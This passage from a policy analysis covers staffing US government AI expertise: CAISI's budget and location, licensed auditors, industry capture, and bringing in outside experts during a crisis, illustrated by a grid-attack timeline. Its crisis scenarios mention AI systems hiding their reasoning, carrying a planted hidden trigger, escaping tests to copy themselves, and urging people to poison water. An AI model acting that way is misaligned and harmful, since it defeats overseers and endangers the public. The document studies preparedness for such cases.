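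The bill gives CAISI no power to regulate, and its testing agreements would stay voluntary. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that CAISI could "do something similar to what they're really doing but maybe a little bit better".

### Moving CAISI out of NIST

Some members of Congress want to move CAISI because the Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth. A finding that delayed a profitable model could put CAISI at odds with the department. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would take CAISI out of NIST but leave it in the Commerce Department. Legislators have also discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense department, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer.

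The Energy Department may be the strongest candidate, since it has weapons scientists, supercomputers and experience keeping secrets. The Pentagon has military expertise, but it is also a large customer of AI companies, and its dispute with Anthropic would handicap a new office that relies on goodwill. The State Department has more experience with diplomacy than with testing models.

Moving CAISI would weaken its connection to an institute with a reputation for neutral measurement, and staff might leave while officials argued about budgets and reporting lines. The Pentagon's AI office left seven of its ten responsible AI posts unfilled while it restructured after its own move.

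The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the commerce secretary study a transfer but would not require it. Part of CAISI may be moving anyway. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to send three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited six months earlier to help manage the office.

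Three people are at least a tenth of CAISI's staff. In the White House they would be closer to decisions, but CAISI would have to test models without them. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press, in the report carried by ABC News, that the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy. An arrangement inside the White House is unlikely to keep such experts in place for long, since each president brings in new staff.

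### Licensing private auditors

A small office could achieve more by supervising other people's tests. Under the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, CAISI would license the auditors of large developers. The auditors would have a right of access to staff, computer systems and unredacted documents, and would report to CAISI at least twice a year. CAISI could order an extra audit after a serious incident and refer violations to the attorney general.

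The access would be much better than some private evaluators get now. Transluce, for instance, needs OpenAI's approval for each extension of its access. The draft would also require developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model within 15 days of discovering it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. If it had been in force, federal officials would probably have learned of the summer's intrusions within about two weeks of the companies noticing them.

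Licensing auditors would reduce CAISI's need for experts less than it might seem. Its staff would have to judge whether each auditor's methods could detect a dangerous model, which is hard for anyone who couldn't run the tests themselves. They would also have to write rules, check for conflicts of interest and handle appeals. An office of 30 could easily end up processing licences instead of doing research.

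Companies might also tell CAISI less if its staff could refer them for prosecution. A separate licensing agency would reduce this problem, but the government would then have to staff two offices from the same small pool of experts.

The draft would also allow only about two years of audits unless Congress renewed the law, because developers would have a year to hire their first auditor and CAISI's legal basis would expire after three years.

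Bullock expects Congress to act in bursts, perhaps after "some scary thing happens". If so, drafting bills in quiet periods is useful even when they fail, because legislators in a hurry will probably use whatever text is available. It would help if they had already worked out who should license the auditors.

### Early access and a plan for when it fails

Egan and colleagues want CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks and other agencies to keep specialists in their own fields. Most of their other recommendations are about getting information to CAISI and making sure somebody uses it.

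Early access to models is central to building lasting expertise. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, also recommended it in a July 2025 paper for RAND. A government that tests a model before release can see what capabilities criminals and rival states may soon have. It can use the time before release to repair networks or buy protective equipment. But a few weeks of access helps little if nobody is ready to begin that work.

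Egan and colleagues want a fallback plan for requiring companies to share information if they stop doing so voluntarily. The plan would need a legal basis, possibly the Defense Production Act, under which the government carried out 17 industrial assessments between 2018 and 2024. But critics said Biden had stretched the act by using it to regulate AI in peacetime, and its main authorities lapsed in September 2025. Congress had not renewed them by 1 November, and a lapse like this could leave the government without the power in an emergency.

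Employees of AI companies can also warn the government when their company won't. General whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes such as fraud, but developing a dangerous AI model may not be illegal. A bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who report a serious danger to public safety or national security. This is among the cheapest of the recommendations, but the government would still need officials who could tell a real danger from an employee's grievance.

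Egan and colleagues propose a permanent AI national security group to turn warnings into decisions. The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead it jointly. The model is the Cyber Response Group, created in 2016, whose members meet regularly, not only in emergencies. Such a group would have given the White House an alternative to the task force it put together after Mythos. The group would write playbooks listing the government's legal options for different dangers and report regularly to Congress. The authors also recommend exercises with companies, reviews after incidents, and talks with allies and adversaries about how to respond to an AI emergency.

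The June 2026 order produced a voluntary form of early access, and CAISI has not received anything close to $59.2 million. The recommendations also rely heavily on the White House. Part of the problem in May and June was that several powerful officials wanted to run the response. Another committee would help only if the president let it settle such disputes.

### Expertise beyond one office

CAISI can advise generals and senators, but they need to know enough to ask it the right questions. Harrigan's proposed AI course for the Pentagon's senior leaders is meant to address this. A short course will not turn an admiral into an evaluator, but it could teach questions that will still be useful when today's models are obsolete: who ran a test, whether the model's safeguards were on, and whether the model could have detected that it was being tested.

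Harrigan also proposes exchanges with companies, where technical staff would see unreleased tools and learn how developers make decisions, which no course can teach. Staff might also return to government hoping to work for the company later.

Exchanges with other governments avoid some of that risk. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let CAISI swap staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries. The obvious partner is Britain's AISI, where a few CAISI employees could learn from a larger team. British staff at CAISI, however, might have trouble getting access to American secrets.

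Special pay would help keep the people companies most want. Egan and colleagues found that the best-paid AI evaluation role in NIST's 2025 budget documents earned $164,000. In November 2025, OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a similar job. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let CAISI pay 15 experts up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000, which is within OpenAI's range but doesn't include shares. But 15 people would fill only about a tenth of the technical posts in the $84 million version. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has no such cap. A bill Senator Todd Young introduced in February 2026 would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035, according to a summary on Congress.wiki, an unofficial site.

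Egan and colleagues also suggest using federally funded research centres, private organisations that work closely with the government over many years. There were 44 in November 2025. These centres can see sensitive data that ordinary contractors cannot, and the Commerce Department already uses one, run by the MITRE Corporation, for cybersecurity. Such a centre could keep a research team together for longer than one administration. The government would still need its own experts to check the work, or it would repeat the mistake NSCAI warned about.

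Congress brings in temporary experts through fellowships. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists there since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists since 2016. A single fellow can change how an office interprets a bill or a company's testimony. But most leave after about a year unless the office has a permanent job for them, and the next fellow has to start over.

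The US Tech Force, whose terms are also short, has the same weakness on a larger scale. The interest it attracted shows demand for the jobs, and registrations for the government's AI procurement course show demand for training, but neither measures what anyone learned. To measure learning, evaluators could give officials a company's test report before and after a course and check whether they got better at finding what was missing. They could judge a hiring programme by how many recruits were still in government three years later and whether any had worked on frontier models.

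### The risk of capture by industry

People who move between AI companies and government may favour their past or future employers, even without meaning to. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a senior technology adviser to Biden used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies Anthropic supported. The adviser and the new staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called this a conflict of interest.

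Ties like these don't show that anyone gave bad advice. Staff may support a company's policy because they believe in it, and may have done so before they met anyone from the company. But the public can't easily tell sincere support from company influence, and rival companies have reason to complain. To address this, Young's bill includes security rules and audits for temporary fellows from outside government.

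Private funding can create the same problem. The Institute for Progress supports a bill to set up a NIST Foundation, through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and partnerships at CAISI. This would be quicker than waiting for Congress, but it would also let developers help fund the office that tests their models. OpenAI has publicly asked for more money and support for CAISI, possibly because it wants a competent tester, a friendly one, or both.

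Fees are safer than voluntary funding, because developers would have to pay them whether or not they liked CAISI's findings. A foundation could accept money only for general training and give donors no say over who gets it. Agencies can also keep staff who came from a developer away from that company's models, and recruit from several competing developers so that no single company's habits dominate.

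Rules that are too strict would also do damage. If nobody who had worked at a frontier developer could join CAISI, the government would lose many of the people most able to spot a misleading company report. It would then depend on the companies' own accounts, which is also a form of capture. The practitioners in IST's survey complained about this dependence on vendors in a government with few industry experts on its staff.

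### Duplicated tests and outdated knowledge

Taxpayers mostly shouldn't pay to test general abilities such as programming, because companies already do. The Institute for Progress says companies are good at these tests, and it assigns few posts to them in either version of its budget. It still wants CAISI to check some of the results.

The case for government testing is much stronger where the government knows something the companies don't, such as weapons secrets. Outside testers also find faults that developers overlook. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that work with CAISI and AISI had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. This is better evidence of CAISI's value than the companies' 2026 documents, in which they credited it with no such finding. But the companies described the two institutes' work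 together, so it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to CAISI.

The speed of AI progress is a harder problem. In the 180 days that officials took to write the AI Action Plan, the length of software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled. An expert who leaves an AI developer for a government job may have outdated knowledge by the time they get a security clearance.

Laws can become outdated just as easily. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That definition will miss dangerous models if developers learn to make them with less computing power. The draft would require CAISI's director to recommend better definitions every year from 2028, and to revoke an auditor's licence if new technology makes the auditor's methods obsolete. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the director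 write the definition and change it when necessary, which is quicker but relies more on the director's judgement.

Some expertise in evaluating AI stays useful long after a particular model is obsolete. An experienced evaluator knows how a test can mislead, which questions a company has avoided and whom to call at the Energy Department. This is a reason to keep a permanent core of staff and bring in others for a year or two from companies, universities and foreign institutes. The temporary staff would add knowledge of the latest models to the permanent staff's experience of earlier evaluations. This would work only if the government could persuade the permanent staff to stay.

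## Could outside experts be brought in during a crisis?

A government that cannot keep enough AI experts on its permanent staff could rely on surge capacity, meaning outside experts whom officials can bring in quickly during a crisis. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) examined whether Washington could do this within days or weeks, and concluded that it was not ready to. The report, produced by the Institute for Law & AI and two partner organisations, draws on interviews with current and former officials and with experts in industry, universities and non-profits. It favours borrowing some experts because hiring them all permanently would cost too much and their knowledge of the newest models would soon go out of date.

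### Seven crises and nine kinds of expert

The researchers asked practitioners to suggest crises that could happen within two to five years. They kept those that would fall to the federal government and in which outside AI experts could help a great deal. The result was seven scenarios:

- A public model works out secret gaps in American satellite coverage from unclassified sources.
- A military warning system raises false alarms and hides its reasoning.
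- A foreign state plants a hidden trigger in an AI system used by critical infrastructure.
- An American cyber-espionage agent escapes from a test and copies itself around the world.
- Hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and publish it.
- An attacker gets round a model's safeguards and makes a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a poison and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

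O'Brien and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of these is. Something similar to the fourth, but milder, happened in the summer of 2026, when companies' models entered real systems during tests.

The report's appendix sorts the experts into nine categories, while the main text lists eight, leaving out security engineering. Some experts study why a model behaves as it does, while others look for poisoned training data, harden models against attack or shut down the chips a model runs on. The infrastructure scenario requires six of the categories and the stolen model scenario only two, so an agency that asked for "AI experts" could easily get the wrong ones.

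Most of these experts work outside government. O'Brien and colleagues found that federal teams were often small and overextended. One interviewee thought the Energy Department's national laboratories had less of a staff shortage than other agencies. Experts who know both AI and a second field, such as biology, are the scarcest, both inside and outside government.

Frontier AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, with skills in nearly every category. But many are foreign nationals, and many own shares that could create a conflict of interest. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND have fewer people with the right skills, but more of them hold security clearances and their employers already work for the government. Doctoral students seldom own company shares, but they are scattered across many universities and are not used to emergencies. Some good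 independent researchers have only a bachelor's degree, so ordinary federal hiring filters may exclude them.

This map is approximate. Interviewees said that even the government has no complete list of its own cleared AI security experts, and companies are reluctant to describe theirs.

### The legal routes

The Institute for Law & AI and its partners compared the ways an agency could bring these people in. The table gives their estimates.

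| Route | Who is eligible | Speed | Pay | Conflict-of-interest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Usually three to six months, sometimes a year | Agency and lender negotiate who pays | Generally the same as for federal employees |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Could be quick, but agencies must review each role | Up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or unpaid | Same as for federal employees, even if unpaid |
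| Schedule A appointment for a "critical hiring need" | Anyone | Possibly days or a couple of weeks; Schedule A hiring usually takes weeks or months | Ordinary federal salary | Same as for federal employees |
| New order under an existing contract | Contractors' staff | Weeks, or up to two months | Set by the contract | Personal rules mostly don't apply; rules on company conflicts do |
| New contract | Contractors' staff | Often several months or more | Set by the contract | Same as for an existing contract |
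| Proposed reserve corps | Experts from any sector, cleared in advance | Intended to be rapid | Federal rate, which employers could top up | Somewhat looser rules for temporary staff |

Each route is limited. For-profit companies cannot lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which excludes most frontier developers. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for company employees, but it does not extend to other agencies. Consultants can come from anywhere, and unpaid ones can keep their normal salary, but they may not do the work of an agency's regular employees or fill in when it is short of staff. The critical-need appointment has no such restriction, but it lasts only 30 days and can be extended only once, for another 30.

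Contracts avoid many of the hiring rules. In cases of "unusual and compelling urgency", an agency can skip full competition between suppliers. It may also be able to redirect contractors who already work for it, if the terms of their contract allow. But contractors cannot make decisions on the government's behalf or direct federal employees.

Agencies can designate employees they expect to serve no more than 130 days in a year as special government employees, who face looser conflict-of-interest rules. These employees can keep collecting their usual salary from a company while they work for the government. They still commit a crime if they take a substantial part in a matter that directly affects their own finances or their employer's, unless they get a waiver.

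Experts brought in through any of these routes still need a security clearance for classified work. A Secret clearance generally takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. An interim clearance can save several months, and one interviewee said the Pentagon had recently cut the wait for one to days or weeks. But some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that they can do little useful work. Illegal drug use in the past year often disqualifies an applicant, even if the drug was marijuana and state law allowed it.

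### Twenty specialists for a power-grid attack

The report describes a cyber crisis in which regional grid operators use an AI model to watch for intrusions. Power flows begin to fluctuate, but the model's reports show no problems, and it no longer flags a kind of probe it used to catch. A hostile state has just invaded an American ally. The operators suspect a hidden trigger in the model, but switching it off would leave them with older systems that monitor less of the grid.

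Suppose the agency in charge wants 20 specialists with access to classified intelligence about the attacker. It asks five people from a federally funded research centre, eight from AI companies, five from universities and two independent researchers. All are American citizens, but only the five from the research centre have clearances, and the agency's contract with the centre lets it redirect them. These numbers and the numbers of refusals below are invented.

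**Day 1.** Officials have no list of suitable people, so they start with the ones they know.

**On day 3**, the five from the research centre begin work. The report supports placing them first, but the date is an assumption. If their clearances had to be transferred from another agency, that alone could take weeks or months.

On day 7, the other employers reply. In this scenario, the companies release five of their eight people and the universities three of their five. A company that sells similar models may need its security staff more that week than at any other time. One expert told the researchers that academics can struggle to get leave for government service even in ordinary times.

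**Day 10.** Company lawyers settle who would be liable if a specialist's advice caused a blackout at a hospital. O'Brien and colleagues mention avoiding liability as a possible motive for companies but don't estimate the delay, so the three days here are a guess. Liability depends partly on how the specialist is brought in. Federal law generally protects government employees from personal lawsuits over negligence at work, but contractors don't get the same protection.

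On day 14, ten people are still available, but one owns shares in the company that built the model and has to withdraw. The agency appoints the other nine under the critical-need rule. Two weeks is near the fast end of the report's estimate, and it doesn't include the few weeks normally needed to provide badges, computers and accounts.

**Day 28.** Eight of the nine receive interim clearances. The ninth used marijuana last year. The agency now has 13 of its 20 specialists.

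**Day 74.** The nine appointments reach their 60-day limit.

The last date matters most if the agency doesn't grant useful interim clearances. These appointments are the fastest way to hire someone, but they would expire before the ordinary clearance process finished. If a Secret clearance takes three months, an investigation that began on day 14 would finish around day 104, a month after the appointments ended. Top Secret clearances would arrive after day 190. The specialists could still examine the model itself if it was unclassified, and the agency could try to move them to another kind of appointment.

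Preparation would solve much of this. If all 20 had joined a reserve and received clearances beforehand, the agency could have had 14 of them within days. The other six would still have been unavailable, because five employers refused and one person had a conflict. At that rate, a reserve would need about 29 people with the right skills to supply 20.

### The administration's reserve

In June 2026, President Trump gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum calls them "top non-governmental experts".

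The memorandum does not specify the reserve's size, budget or pay, whether members would receive clearances in advance, or who could call them up. Officials could meet the deadline by starting work, without recruiting anybody. There appears to be no public count of members, or public evidence that anyone has joined.

*America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, a commentary from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes the idea but points out that the reserve has no funding of its own and no legal basis to help it survive a change of administration. The group wants Congress to use the annual defence act to create a reserve of people with security clearances. Earlier, in March 2026, the America First Policy Institute proposed a similar scheme, a part-time reserve attached to the US Tech Force.

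In 2021 NSCAI proposed a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps, whose members would work for the government for at least 38 days a year. Legislators introduced a bill for a similar corps that year, but it did not become law. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security recruited about 50 people for an AI Corps, as employees rather than reservists. Some have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave.

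That department may also be an awkward partner for the new reserve. The memorandum directs the personnel office to coordinate with the department, which has more experience of emergencies than most agencies. But several researchers at frontier AI companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they would be less likely to join a programme it sponsored, because they disliked its bureaucracy and objected to some of its work. O'Brien and colleagues also consider three other homes for a reserve. The White House has prestige but little capacity to run one, the Energy Department has scientists but does not specialise in emergencies, and placing it at NIST would add to CAISI's already heavy workload.

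### What disaster reserves have achieved

An agency with long experience of emergencies can send thousands of people to a crisis and still lack enough qualified ones. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, has reservists who work only when called up, and it can also borrow staff from other agencies. In 2017 it had to respond to three major hurricanes and severe wildfires within a few months. GAO later found that at the peak of the deployment, in October, 54 per cent of FEMA's staff were working in roles for which they did not hold the agency's "Qualified" rating. The figure covers all deployed staff, so it doesn't show how reservists alone performed.

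FEMA's reservists also had trouble with employers. Military reservists have a legal right to return to their civilian jobs after a deployment, but FEMA's reservists lacked that right until Congress gave it to them in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues want similar protection for AI reservists. This would help a university researcher whose department objected to a deployment, but it might do less for someone at an AI company who feared losing a place on an important project.

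An AI reserve would be harder to keep ready than FEMA's, because hurricanes give FEMA's reservists practice every year, while AI reservists might go years without being called up. Former officials warned O'Brien and colleagues that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because members come from different institutions and may not know who is in charge. Their report suggests holding exercises perhaps twice a year, alongside AI conferences that many members would attend anyway.

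### Experts with a stake in the answer

The most serious objection to borrowing experts is that many of the best ones work for companies whose models may have caused the crisis. In the grid case, investigators would have to decide whether a foreign state planted the trigger or the developer overlooked an obvious weakness. The developer's engineers know the model best, but their employer could lose a lot of money if it were found to have overlooked the weakness. Engineers from a rival company would have an incentive to blame the developer, and they might learn its trade secrets.

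O'Brien and colleagues argue that a surge carries less risk than longer exchanges between industry and government because the work would last only days or weeks and would be mostly technical, with little say over policy. The point about duration is reasonable, but the point about technical work is weaker because a technical finding can determine who is blamed. If an engineer reports that a fault was impossible to detect, regulators and courts may treat the company very differently.

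The report's proposed safeguards include keeping borrowed staff away from certain information and decisions, limiting the length of their assignments, telling Congress when agencies use them and barring them from making policy. These would help. But the report also proposes using the looser rules for special government employees, which would let a company keep paying someone who was investigating a crisis in its own industry. Even then, criminal conflict-of-interest law would probably bar the developer's engineers from the inquiry unless they received waivers.

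The government could get much of the help it needs from the developer's engineers without hiring them. They could hand over records, explain how they trained the model and answer questions openly as company representatives. People from research centres or non-profits could then check what the engineers said. This would be slower than putting the engineers on the government's team, but it would be clear that they were not neutral investigators.

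Political disputes could narrow the choice further. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, such as the policy that suppliers should not be able to disable or alter military AI. Agencies may make exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing information about threats, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Officials might therefore need an exception before asking a company that had fallen out with the government for help.

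### The staff a surge depends on

Government also needs capable people in place before a surge starts. They have to recognise that a strange reading on the grid might be an AI problem and decide which of the nine kinds of expert to call. Federal hiring teams often know too little about AI to tell those experts apart, and interviewees said many teams were short of staff even in normal times. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that agencies list the AI security experts they already have and train or recruit people who can hire more.

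Officials must also be able to judge the outsiders' advice and come up with alternatives. Federal guidance already requires this for the most sensitive contract work. In the grid case, one specialist might recommend switching the model off immediately while another warned that this would leave the operators unable to monitor the grid. The official in charge would have to ask what evidence each had, and notice if neither had tested the older system.

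Permanent staff can also act before outside experts arrive. In June 2026, officials had about a day to decide what to do about Fable 5. In the grid case, even the five specialists with clearances did not start until day three.
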